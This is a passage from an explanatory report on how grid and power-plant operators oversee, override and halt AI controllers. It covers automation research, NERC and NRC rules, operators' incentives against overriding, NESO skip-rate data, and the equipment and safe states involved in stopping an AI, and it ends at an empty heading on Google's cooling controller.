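Automation can also hide the fault that will require a takeover, because a controller compensates for a growing problem until it no longer can. Suppose an AI holds the voltage at a substation steady by drawing more and more reactive power from a battery. The voltage on the operator's screen looks normal all afternoon. When the battery reaches its limit, the voltage moves suddenly, and the operator takes over with no reserve left. A display showing how much of its range the controller had used would have warned the operator earlier.

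Operators lose skill more slowly than they lose awareness. Experienced plant operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that a skilled operator who has spent years only monitoring may become inexperienced again, and may cause these swings when taking over. The operator then has trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own last action. Operators usually take over because something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual after years of monitoring have left them with less.

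Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned their skills in the manual era, and that later generations would lack them. The same could happen with AI on the grid. A company that tests its AI with staff who have twenty years of manual switching experience learns little about how the next generation will cope when the AI fails.

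### Experiments that varied the degree of automation

Automation can do more or less of a task, as in NERC's three modes: decision support, co-pilot and active control. Some researchers expect that the more automation does, the better performance will be while it works and the more performance will suffer when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They had earlier tested it in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of 18 experiments.

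The experiments used different tasks and scores, so the meta-analysis compared only rankings. For each experiment it calculated Kendall's τ, which in its basic form is

τ = (A − B) / (A + B)

The formula compares every pair of conditions. A is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition scored higher, and B is the number in which it scored lower. An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs. If more automation went with a higher score in two pairs and a lower score in one, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A τ of +1 means that every increase in automation raised the score, and −1 means that every increase lowered it.

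| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

In one of the experiments, participants had to keep the values of a simulated process on target. With more automation, they tended to perform better while the automation worked (τ = +0.91), but they tended to perform worse once they had to do the task by hand (τ = −0.82) and to have poorer awareness (τ = −0.71). Other experiments found no such pattern, and in two of them awareness improved with more automation.

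The averages show the direction of an effect but not its size. A τ of −0.34 could come from operators who were a few seconds slower or from operators who lost control completely. "Broke down" also meant that the automation stopped and people had to take over. An AI that keeps running and gives a wrong recommendation is a different problem, because the operator gets no signal that it has failed. The awareness measure partly covers this case, since it counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness.

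The most useful result for control rooms is that automating the choice of action, as well as the analysis of information, tended to improve normal performance but worsen performance after a breakdown. In the six experiments that compared these two degrees of automation, the average τ was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. People seem to keep track of a process better when they have to choose the actions themselves. However, the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. The result is a reason to be careful with AI that recommends actions, but the evidence is too limited to rely on alone.

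### Whether the results hold for licensed operators

Most participants in these 18 experiments were students. Only three experiments used experts, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. A licensed operator knows the process far better than a student who learned it that morning, and works with a crew and procedures.

The best-known test with plant operators contradicts the lumberjack effect. In the experiment Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator that reproduced a nuclear power plant's whole control room. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, and the experiment did not find the expected changes in workload or in performance when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning advise designers to be cautious about applying results from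 simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect properly. The automation was a computer system that helped crews through their test procedures, and it never failed. The fault was in a plant valve. Working automation should help crews deal with a broken valve, and more automation may well help more. They also object that awareness was measured by asking operators how important various readings were at a given moment. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators' own ratings did fit the idea that more automation left them further out of the loop.

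Each condition also had only eight crews. If more automation raised the share of crews that mishandle a fault from 10% to 30%, two or three of the eight would mishandle it instead of about one, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. Wickens and colleagues consider it an open question whether the effect occurs in complex real work.

The reply's main point is convincing. The nuclear experiment tested a working tool in a faulty plant, but overseeing AI mostly concerns a faulty tool, such as the system that recommended overloading line C. The experiment is still good evidence against the simpler claim that more automation always makes crews less aware. In an answer to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning raise a broader objection: they doubt that data of this kind can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because such systems differ from simple ones in kind and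 not only in degree. If so, a grid company can't rely on a laboratory figure and has to test its own tools on its own operators.

There is much less evidence from grid operators. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to study operators who use a neural network that recommends how to prepare for the loss of a line or generator. The method records how long the operator takes, how many changes they make to the grid, and how far the grid remains outside its limits. It also measures heart rate variability, which tends to fall as mental workload rises, and collects the operator's own reports of workload and trust. The paper reports a trial with one pilot participant, which can show whether the method is workable but not how operators as a group respond to the AI. The GridOptions study at TenneT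 had more participants but included no wrong recommendations.

Nuclear power has a better system for collecting such data. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has used experiments with licensed operators, records from their simulator training, and laboratory studies of novices, and considers that each source has strengths and weaknesses. One of its programmes also studies formerly licensed operators. Similar records from grid training simulators would help answer questions that experiments with students cannot.

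Even a large amount of data may not settle whether automation reduces attention. Researchers have studied partly automated driving intensively, yet *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, and others did not.

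Licensed operators probably start with an advantage over students, because they understand the process and can recognise an implausible recommendation. But an experiment that lasts hours or days cannot show what happens after a year of correct recommendations, so it may underestimate complacency and can hardly measure loss of skill.

### Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's

A company can hide the AI's recommendation until operators have entered their own. The operators then have to look at the state of the grid, and they get regular practice. If the two recommendations differ, the operators also have a concrete reason to investigate.

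Bainbridge's arguments partly support this idea. She notes that people who follow advice get no practice in thinking, and react more slowly and less smoothly than people who work out the actions themselves. But she cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

At three minutes each, working out all 100 recommendations in the earlier example would take operators five hours a day, while working out five chosen at random would take 15 minutes. Urgent actions should be exempt, because the delay could do more harm than the AI's occasional errors.

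### Planting errors

Planted errors are wrong recommendations that the company inserts on purpose and blocks from reaching the equipment. If 1 in 1,000 genuine recommendations is wrong and the system makes 100 a day, adding one planted error a day would raise the error rate to about 1 in 92, giving operators a better reason to check. Planted errors can also be used as a formal test of oversight.

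Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to increase the rate of computer failures artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. In the example, ten out of eleven errors would be planted. Operators might start rejecting good advice, or learn to recognise the planted errors and miss real ones that look different. Telling operators about the programme and revealing each planted error straight after their decision should reduce the damage to trust, though this is reasoning rather than an empirical finding.

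Errors in training carry less risk than errors on the job. Experimenters have found that people who experience an automation failure during training use the automation differently afterwards. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included such training, so a company that trains its operators this way may see better results than those experiments did.

### Regular manual operation

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, and using a simulator where that is impractical. On the grid, an operator might plan the switching for one region without the AI every Tuesday morning. This is a sensible way to keep up a skill, but Bainbridge based the suggestion on how skills fade and did not report testing it.

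Simulators can, within limits, prepare operators for a storm in a way that practice on quiet mornings can't. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies for diagnosis as well as specific responses. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

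Some operators may welcome practice at manual control. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She linked this to the value people place on their skill, and described monitoring without that skill as very boring but very responsible work.

### Changing the workload

Reducing workload can give an overloaded operator time to check the AI, but it could make complacency worse in an operator who already has little to do. In older studies that Bainbridge reviews, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, people let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy.

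The effect on the operator's attention depends on which work the company automates. An AI that fills in outage forms gives the operator time to check recommendations, but one that takes over the checks removes the work that keeps the operator informed. Limiting review to half-hour periods, with other tasks in between, would also fit the findings on vigilance.

### Leaving the choice to the operator

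A company can also use AI that only analyses the situation. It could show which lines are overloaded and how much each possible action would relieve them, without recommending that the operator open line L. The meta-analysis supports this approach where the operator's ability to take over after a failure is a serious concern, but the evidence on this point comes from very few experiments.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved in a changing task. In the meta-analysis, more automation in this study was associated with better awareness but also a higher workload, and had almost no relation to performance after a breakdown. Across all its studies, the meta-analysis found no degree of automation that improves normal performance without worsening performance when the automation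 fails, so a company that chooses a middle level still needs to train its operators to take over.

Bainbridge expected the need for training to be greatest where automation is most successful, because operators there almost never have to intervene. This makes it risky for a company to cut staff by all the hours an AI saves. Operators need some of those hours for simulator sessions and manual work, and the company has to schedule that time before it decides how many people it needs.

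## Who may override the system, and what it costs them

An operator who can still spot a wrong recommendation must also be free to reject it. Formal authority is the right to act, granted by law, reliability standards, a licence or company procedures. Practical authority means the operator can use that right at three in the morning without phoning a manager, and will not suffer for it if the AI turns out to have been correct. In North America, operators have considerable formal authority, although regulators wrote the rules with people and conventional software in mind. Practical authority depends much more on the employer.

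### The duty to act on the grid

NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard (TOP-001) requires every company that runs high-voltage lines to act to keep its area reliable. It can act directly, for instance by opening a line, or issue an operating instruction to another company. Balancing authorities have the same duty. A company that receives an operating instruction must comply unless it physically cannot, or unless complying would violate a safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirement. If it can't comply, it must tell the company that gave the instruction.

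Reliability coordinators, which watch wider regions, have a matching duty under IRO-001, NERC's *Reliability Coordination* standard. A draft of that standard, NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2014), explains that it refers to operating instructions in general instead of special emergency directives because FERC, the federal energy regulator, believed that such orders should bind at all times. That includes a decision to keep a line in service on a normal day. An AI model can be wrong on a normal day, and the operator's order to do something else is binding then too.

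These duties come from version 6 of TOP-001 and version 4 of IRO-001. The effective dates for both standards are in separate implementation plans, which a company has to check to find out which version applies.

Most of the duties fall on companies rather than their employees. Only two of TOP-001's requirements mention the operators on shift, and both make the company give them the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of control equipment and of the tools that monitor and assess the grid.

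### Whether the grid rules cover AI

None of TOP-001's requirements mentions AI, so their effect depends on what the operator wants to do.

Rejecting a recommendation is the easiest case. NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel. An AI recommendation doesn't meet that definition, so nobody has a duty to obey it, and an operator who refuses can point to the duty to keep the grid reliable. TOP-001 also requires companies to use the most restrictive limit when operating limits differ. In the line C example, that would mean using the engineers' 380 megawatts rather than the 450 in the database.

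If line L belongs to another company, an operator who approves the AI's recommendation has to order that company to open the line, which makes the recommendation a binding instruction. An operator at the other company who knows about the damaged fitting on line C can refuse on equipment grounds, but not merely because they distrust the AI. The operator who issues the instruction may therefore be the last person with the right to reject the recommendation on judgement alone.

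The rules for halting the AI are less clear. If the AI counts as one of the company's monitoring and assessment tools, the company must tell its reliability coordinator and affected neighbours about any planned outage, and about any unplanned outage of 30 minutes or more. The company must also make sure that a person or a tool assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, so if the AI does this, its fallback must take over within that time.

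An operator with authority over planned outages could refuse a vendor who wanted to update the model an hour before a storm. But the right to approve an outage someone else has planned is different from the right to switch the AI off on one's own initiative, which TOP-001 does not expressly grant. The company therefore has to write that right into its procedures. Under closed-loop control, where an AI sends commands to a plant with no person involved, it is doubtful whether those commands are operating instructions, and the plant's operator may not know whether to treat them as such.

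### Departing from a nuclear licence

A US nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which limit how the owner may run the plant and set out what staff must do when equipment is out of service. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules used to allow no departures from these specifications, as the agency explained in its proposed rule change, *Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications in an Emergency*.

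Section 50.54(x) of the federal rules allows a licensee to depart from a licence condition or technical specification in an emergency. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety. It is allowed only if no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. Under section 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, a 2008 notice, clarifies that this is the lowest-ranking person who may approve it.

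This wording is from about June 2026. The eCFR records further changes in July to Part 50, which contains this section, so plant owners should check the current text.

The rule lets a senior operator in the control room approve a departure from the licence without first reaching an executive or the regulator. The words "immediately apparent" also direct attention to what the crew could see at the time, rather than to what investigators find out later. But others may still question the decision. When the Commission voted on the proposal in 1982, one commissioner asked that the NRC carefully consider the circumstances before any enforcement action, which implies that such action remained possible.

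Outside emergencies, a plant owner needs the regulator's cooperation to depart from a licence condition. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes cases in which following the licence would force a shutdown or power reduction without any safety benefit. The NRC can then decide not to enforce the condition.

An operator who rejects an AI recommendation does not normally need any of these exceptions, because a recommendation is not a licence condition. The exceptions would matter if a future licence required an AI system to stay in service and the operator wanted to halt it. In an emergency, a senior operator could approve the halt under 50.54(x), provided no permitted action would protect the public equally well. The rule would not apply if the AI behaved oddly but there was no emergency. A company that accepts such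 a licence condition should therefore negotiate, at the same time, the right to halt the AI.

A newer set of rules, Part 53, contains the same emergency power, but another of its provisions reduces the need for an operator. In load following, a plant varies its output to match electricity demand. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, in the version of July 2026, permits this if at least one of three safeguards can immediately refuse a requested change that could make the plant unsafe: a protection system with extra-cautious settings, an automated control system, or a licensed operator. A plant owner could therefore meet this requirement with software alone, though it may still give operators the right to refuse. During load following, Part 53 also waives its usual rule that a licensed operator must monitor the plant while someone adjusts equipment that can affect the reactor's power.

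### Protection for people who intervene

After the 2003 blackout, the U.S.-Canada task force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines. It also wanted regulators to state publicly that such load shedding is not a sign of failure. Operators need this protection because people notice the disruption an intervention causes but often can't see what it prevented. If an operator had cut off 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron that afternoon, the customers who lost power would have complained, and nobody could have shown that the cut had prevented a blackout for 50 million people.

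Switching off an AI has the same problem, since a prevented error leaves little trace. However, the recommendation applies only to load shedding that follows approved guidelines, and an operator who halts an AI because its behaviour seems wrong is neither shedding load nor following those guidelines.

Nuclear workers have a separate protection in section 50.7, "Employee protection", of the NRC's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*. It prohibits companies from punishing employees for raising safety concerns or refusing to break the rules. An operator who reports that an AI is unsafe could invoke it. It less clearly protects an operator who halts the AI, costs the company an evening's income, and turns out to have been wrong.

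A company can close much of this gap with its own guidelines. It could authorise any operator to halt the AI if a power-flow study contradicts it, if its data are more than ten minutes old, or if the operator can't explain its behaviour. The last condition is the most important, because no list will include every failure. The company should also state in the guidelines that it won't penalise operators for honest false alarms. Staff will believe this only after they have seen a colleague raise a false alarm and not be penalised.

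### Why an operator may hold back

A simple calculation shows how a company and its operator can reach different decisions from the same evidence. Let p be the probability that a recommendation is wrong, H the harm from accepting it if it is wrong, and C the cost of rejecting it if it is right. Accepting has an expected cost of p·H, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C. Rejecting is better when

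p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a wrong switching action costs a grid company $2 million on average, and rejecting a correct recommendation costs $20,000 because a more expensive power plant has to run. The company is then better off if the operator rejects any recommendation with more than about a 1% chance of being wrong.

The operator faces different consequences. Rejecting a correct recommendation might mean a written report and an awkward conversation, which can count as 1 unit of trouble. Accepting a wrong one might bring only 4 units, because "the system recommended it" is a good excuse. By the same formula, the operator's threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

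In the earlier warning-system example, a recommendation with a warning had a 4.5% chance of being wrong. If there was no time to check, the company would want the operator to reject it, but an operator who weighed only personal consequences would accept it. For that operator to reject it, the company would have to cut the trouble a false alarm causes them by more than four-fifths. Most operators also care about the grid, so the gap between what the company wants and what they do is probably smaller in practice, but their personal incentives still favor accepting the recommendation.

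Lost revenue is the most direct pressure against overriding the system. British batteries earned the equivalent of £64,000 per megawatt a year from June to August 2026, according to Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026). At that rate, a 100-megawatt battery earns about £17,500 a day. An operator who halts the AI that trades the battery's energy risks some of that income, though a simpler controller may still earn part of it. The next day's accounts will show the loss but not any damage the operator prevented.

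Paperwork can have a similar effect if the company asks for reasons only when an operator disagrees with the AI. With six warnings a day and a 20-minute report for every rejection, an operator who rejected all six recommendations would spend two hours writing, while accepting them would take six clicks. Engineers need the reasons for rejections to improve the model, but they could let the operator pick a reason from a short list and collect the details after the shift. They could also ask operators to explain a random sample of acceptances, so that agreeing with the AI is not always easier.

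Productivity targets make things worse if they count every rejection as a failure. A manager may want a high acceptance rate as proof that an expensive system was worth buying, but operators can reach 100% by accepting every recommendation without reading it.

Vendors can also hold some of the practical authority. Suppose a battery owner pays a vendor to run its batteries, and the contract guarantees a minimum income except in hours when the owner's staff override the software. The owner's operator may override at any time, but doing so shifts the financial risk from the vendor to the owner. The operator has even less authority if the control room has no stop button and has to ask the vendor to halt the software. If the contract kept the guarantee in force during reasonable safety halts, the operator could order one without putting the owner's guaranteed income at risk.

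The last deterrent is blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), describes how responsibility for a failure can fall on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

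An operator who expects to take the blame could become more cautious and check everything, but seems at least as likely to choose whichever action is easiest to defend afterwards. If the company treats the AI as more reliable than its staff, that action is accepting the AI's recommendation. Logs can protect operators if they record what was on the screen, how long the operator had to decide and which controls worked, as well as who clicked the button.

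### The case against overriding freely

Companies have good reasons not to let operators override the AI whenever they like. If the AI is usually right, most rejections will be mistakes. Some will be dangerous, for instance if an operator rejects a sound switching action and leaves an overloaded line in service.

Overriding the system can be worthwhile even when most rejections are mistaken. Suppose that 1 recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and would cost $2 million if followed. Suppose also that an operator rejects 10 in every 1,000 and catches the wrong one half the time. On average, 9.5 of the 10 rejections (95%) are needless. At $20,000 each, they cost $190,000. Catching half of the errors saves $1 million on average, so the company gains $810,000 per 1,000 recommendations.

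If an error costs only $100,000, the same rejections save $50,000 but cost $190,000, so the company would do better without them. A company can therefore reasonably give operators wide freedom to reject actions that might cause an outage, but less freedom to change which of two plants runs because they prefer one.

Overrides also raise a concern about fairness, because each one can move income from one company to another in an electricity market. An operator who routinely calls on a familiar gas plant instead of a cheaper battery harms the battery's owner and raises costs for consumers, even if the power supply is never interrupted. The owner cannot tell whether the operator had a good reason.

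Requiring approval before each override would reduce these problems but would take away the operator's practical authority when it matters most. Reviewing overrides afterwards preserves that authority, as long as the review looks for patterns and doesn't punish each mistake. Market operators already keep the records that such reviews need, although these mostly cover conventional optimisation software rather than AI.

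### Adjusted forecasts in California

At the California grid company CAISO, operators can raise or lower the demand forecast before the dispatch program uses it. If the forecast is 30,000 megawatts and an operator adds 1,000, the program schedules enough generation for 31,000.

Operators mainly add megawatts to the forecast around the evening, when solar output falls quickly and a forecast error is hard to make up for. The extra plants are ready if demand reaches 31,000 megawatts, but if it stays at 30,000, consumers have paid for plants they did not need, and the market price may have been too high. CAISO's market monitor publishes when operators change the forecast and by how much.

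An operator who changes the demand forecast is overriding an input. The program still calculates correctly, but it cannot detect that the operator disagreed with the original forecast. A company that wants to learn from such overrides has to keep both forecasts and compare them with actual demand. Even this comparison can be unfair to the operator, who may have changed the forecast as a precaution against something that does not happen every evening.

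### Skipped batteries in Britain

Britain publishes a rate at which its control room departs from price order. In the Balancing Mechanism, operators of plants and batteries submit prices for raising or lowering their output, and engineers at NESO, the system operator, choose among these options to balance supply and demand. NESO records a skip when the control room accepts a more expensive option over an available cheaper one.

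NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) gives a skip rate of 39% for July. This is the energy skipped (241 gigawatt-hours) divided by what NESO calls the in-merit volume (615 gigawatt-hours).

| Month | Skip rate |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 43% |
| December 2025 | 32% |
| April 2026 | 31% |
| May 2026 | 30% |
| June 2026 | 35% |
| July 2026 | 39% |

The skip rate averaged 31% from January to June 2026, just above NESO's target of 30%. July's rate was higher than in April, May or June, but 2.4 percentage points lower than in July 2025. Over that year, the energy skipped by the control room rose by 18%, but the rate fell because the in-merit volume rose by 25%.

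These figures combine all offers to raise output and all bids to lower it, and NESO's definition does not single out batteries. The rate for batteries alone may be different, and Modo Energy reported in September 2026 that it was getting worse.

Speed used to be an important reason for skips. Suppose an engineer needs 500 megawatts within two minutes and can send either one instruction to a large gas plant or ten instructions to 50-megawatt batteries. The batteries may be cheaper, but instructing them takes longer. Energy-Storage.news' *Great Britain's battery fleet dispatching 47% more energy* reports that larger batteries once ran more often because they were easier to dispatch in time. After the control room relaunched software that sends instructions to many batteries at once, size no longer made a difference and price mattered more.

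Battery owners had complained before then. Energy-Storage.news reported that a trade body had calculated that the control room skipped large batteries 80% of the time between November 2022 and May 2023, at a cost to consumers of about £150 million. The trade body blamed old computer systems and manual processes. It represented the companies losing income. Its 80% figure covers only batteries, so it is not comparable with NESO's rates. In 2024 NESO promised an improved dispatch algorithm and more resources in the control room, according to Energy-Storage.news.

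In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, attributes the fall in skip rates during 2025 to many small improvements in data, software and procedures. The control room took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, or about one every 13 seconds. No engineer could consider each one carefully at that pace, so even with better software, some skips will result more from a lack of time than from judgement.

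Other skips are justified. NESO says some are due to the physical behaviour of plants or the limits of the grid, and others to seeking the lowest cost over a whole day. A battery may offer the lowest price at 5 p.m. but be more valuable at 7. It may also hold too little energy. If the grid needs 100 megawatts for two hours and the cheapest battery can supply that for only 30 minutes, a sensible engineer might choose a gas plant. NESO expects new data on how much energy each battery has available to improve these decisions.

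A skip rate of 39% includes skips caused by good judgement, poor judgement, lack of time and missing information, so it does not measure how often engineers disagreed with the software or how often they were wrong. A company that counts rejections of an AI's recommendations will have the same problem. It can learn more by examining a sample of the rejections and recording which of these reasons applied.

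NESO's target also shows how hard it is to discourage bad overrides without discouraging good ones. NESO's *Skip Rate Reduction Target* (2026), a letter to the industry, acknowledges that skips deprive owners of opportunities and cost consumers money, and that owners want skips to be predictable. A target of 30% leaves room for unavoidable skips, whereas a target of zero would push engineers to follow price order even when the grid could not safely accommodate it. The target applies to NESO as a whole. If NESO set the same figure for each engineer, those who worked during difficult conditions would look worse than colleagues with quiet shifts.

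The published rate also leaves out some decisions. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports high skip rates for households and other consumers who offer to change their demand in congested parts of the grid. NESO planned to publish these rates in the third quarter of 2026 and investigate the causes.

Engineers in Britain may soon have more reason to question AI as well. NESO is rebuilding its national demand forecast with machine learning and expected to put the new models into service in the same quarter. In July the existing forecast was off by an average of 813 megawatts, compared with a five-year July average of 525, partly because of computer problems and hard-to-predict sunshine. If NESO records every change engineers make to the new forecast, along with the reason and the actual demand, it will have direct evidence of when people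 improve an AI's output and when they make it worse.

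## How an AI controller is overridden, stopped and replaced

An operator with the authority to stop an AI also needs equipment that can stop it and something to take over its work. This is easy with an advisory system, because nothing happens until a person acts. For closed-loop control, engineers have to design the plant with a way to stop the AI. An override blocks or replaces a specific command while the AI keeps running. A halt takes the AI out of service and hands its task to a fallback, which can be a person, a procedure or a simpler controller.

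### The equipment behind the stop button

A hypothetical power plant, with invented figures throughout, has a boiler that should supply steam to the turbine at 540 degrees Celsius. A protection system shuts the turbine down if the steam reaches 570. An AI controls the temperature through a valve that sprays water into the steam, and opening the valve further makes the steam cooler.

The valve gets its commands through a selector, a switch that connects it to the AI, to a conventional controller or to a setting that the operator enters by hand. If the selector sits in the plant's control system, between the AI and the valve, it works even when the AI has frozen. A button that only sends the AI software a request to stop has no effect if the software has frozen.

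The control system also limits what the AI may command. If a is the valve opening that the AI requests, the valve receives

u = min(max(a, a_min), a_max)

With limits of 10% and 80%, a request to close the valve completely leaves it 10% open. An operator can use the same limits as an override, for instance by raising the minimum to 30% and letting the AI control the valve above that. The AI then needs to receive the valve's actual position. Otherwise it may issue a more extreme command when the first doesn't have the expected effect.

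A halt should not make the valve jump. A common type of conventional controller calculates the opening as

u = K·e + I

where e is how many degrees the steam is above its target, K is the strength of the immediate response, and I is a running total that grows while the steam is too hot and shrinks while it is too cold. Suppose the AI has left the valve 20% open, the steam is 12 degrees too hot, and K is 1.5 percentage points per degree, so K·e is 18. If I still has the value 40 from the last time the controller ran, the valve jumps from 20% to 58%, and the sudden cooling can damage the turbine. To avoid this, the software sets I to 2 at the moment of transfer. The controller then starts at 20% and opens the valve gradually. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. Its drawback is that the fallback starts from the AI's last command, even when that command was the reason for the halt.

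A watchdog is a timer that switches to the fallback if the AI stops sending valid commands. If the AI sends a command every ten seconds, the watchdog might wait for thirty. It should also check the age of the data behind each command, because a stalled model can keep repeating its last output. A shorter wait limits the damage from a stall, but a brief network delay could then trigger the fallback unnecessarily.

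When trouble starts after an update, support engineers can restore the earlier version of the model. They also need a stored copy of its settings and data connections, because an old model may misread a sensor that someone has since replaced. Restoring the model won't help if the trouble comes from a change in the plant rather than the software. Restoration also takes time, so the operator halts the AI first and the engineers work while the fallback runs.

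The turbine's protection system has to be independent of all this equipment. It needs its own thermometer, its own logic and its own way of cutting off the steam, and the AI must not be able to change its settings. The protection system can then act whether the AI, the conventional controller or the operator made the mistake. But it acts by shutting the turbine down, so the grid loses the plant's entire output at once.

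### One halt from decision to stable state

At two in the afternoon, the operator of this plant notices that the AI is closing the spray valve although the steam is already too hot.

| Time | Steam | Valve | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | 548 °C | 28% | The operator notices the wrong response |
| 14:00:40 | 551 °C | 22% | A second thermometer confirms the reading |
| 14:01:00 | 552 °C | 20% | The operator turns the selector to the conventional controller |
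| 14:02:00 | 555 °C | 31% | The temperature peaks |
| 14:05:00 | 546 °C | 34% | The steam cools; the operator keeps the plant's output constant |
| 14:12:00 | 540 °C | 33% | The temperature reaches its target |
| 14:22:00 | 540 °C | 33% | After ten steady minutes, the operator considers the plant stable |

The operator checks the second thermometer because the conventional controller uses the same main thermometer as the AI. If the main thermometer were faulty, switching to the conventional controller would repeat the AI's mistake, and the operator would have to set the valve by hand.

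Turning the selector takes a second, but the plant needs another 21 minutes to settle. The steam keeps getting hotter for the first minute, and an operator who has never practised a halt could conclude that the fallback has failed too and start adjusting the valve as well. Keeping the output constant helps, because a change in the boiler's fire would disturb the temperature again while the controller is still correcting it.

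Afterwards the operator locks the AI out so that it cannot resume control by itself, records the time and the model version, calls the support engineer and tells the next shift. Without the lock, a restart of the AI's server could put the unrepaired model back in control of the valve.

### Why "switch it off" is incomplete

After an AI controller is halted, the boiler still burns fuel and customers still draw power, so something else has to take over control immediately. Stopping the process as well is complicated. POWER's *No Boots on Deck?*, an industry article about a North Sea oil and gas project, explains that pumps, compressors and subsurface drives have to stop and restart in a precise sequence, and that one misstep can lose as much as a week of production.

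The fallback may also be worse than the AI. Suppose the AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a harmful mistake in any hour, and the fallback has a 5 in 1,000 chance. On a normal day, halting the AI makes harm five times as likely. If the AI has lost part of its data and its chance of a harmful mistake rises to 1 in 10, halting it makes harm one-twentieth as likely. The operator therefore has to know how likely the fallback is to cause harm, as well as how likely the AI is.

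A company can make its fallback controller less reliable by changing how it runs the plant, even if the controller itself stays the same. Suppose the AI keeps the steam temperature within 3 degrees of the target, while the conventional controller lets it swing by 15. If the company relies on the AI's precision to raise the target from 540 to 560 degrees, the first swing after the AI is halted could reach 570 and shut the turbine down. The company would have to either lower the target before halting the AI or give up the higher target altogether.

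Stopping an AI controller at the wrong moment can itself disturb the grid. Suppose the controller runs a fleet of batteries that is supplying 1,000 megawatts on a winter evening. If the stop button sets every battery's output to zero, the grid loses as much power as if a large power plant had failed. On the 30,000-megawatt grid in the earlier example, the frequency would initially fall by about 0.21 hertz per second. Reducing the output by 50 megawatts a minute would take twenty minutes and give other plants time to replace it. Stopping the controller halfway through a switching sequence can also leave a substation in a layout that nobody has studied.

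A gradual handover is dangerous, however, if the AI is doing harm. For example, a battery charging at full power during a shortage should stop at once. The control room may therefore need two commands, one for an immediate stop and one for a gradual handover, and operators have to practise choosing between them.

### What counts as a safe state

A safe state is a condition the system can stay in without the AI, and without harm to people, equipment or supply, long enough for someone to decide what to do next. Safe states differ between systems.

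| System | Safe state after a halt | A tempting but unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant | Steady output under conventional control, with protection in service; if that fails, an orderly shutdown | Cutting power to all the controls |
| Grid recommendation tool | The screen shows that the tool is out of service, old recommendations disappear, and the grid keeps a layout that operators have studied | Reversing every switching action that the tool recommended |
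| Battery fleet | Output moves gradually to a schedule agreed with the grid operator, and automatic frequency response stays on | Setting every battery to zero |

Some plants still need control after shutdown. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so its safe state includes working cooling.

Operators can easily stop a recommendation tool such as GridOptions, but stopping it does not reverse the changes they have already made to the grid on its advice. If they opened two couplers earlier in the day on its recommendation, closing them again could overload the line that the change was meant to relieve. Operators should first run a study of the current layout and of any change they want to make.

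A battery's safe state is temporary because the battery runs out. One storing 100 megawatt-hours can discharge at 100 megawatts for an hour. The fallback therefore has to account for each battery's charge, and the owner and the grid operator have to agree beforehand on what happens when a battery runs out.

### Google's cooling controller

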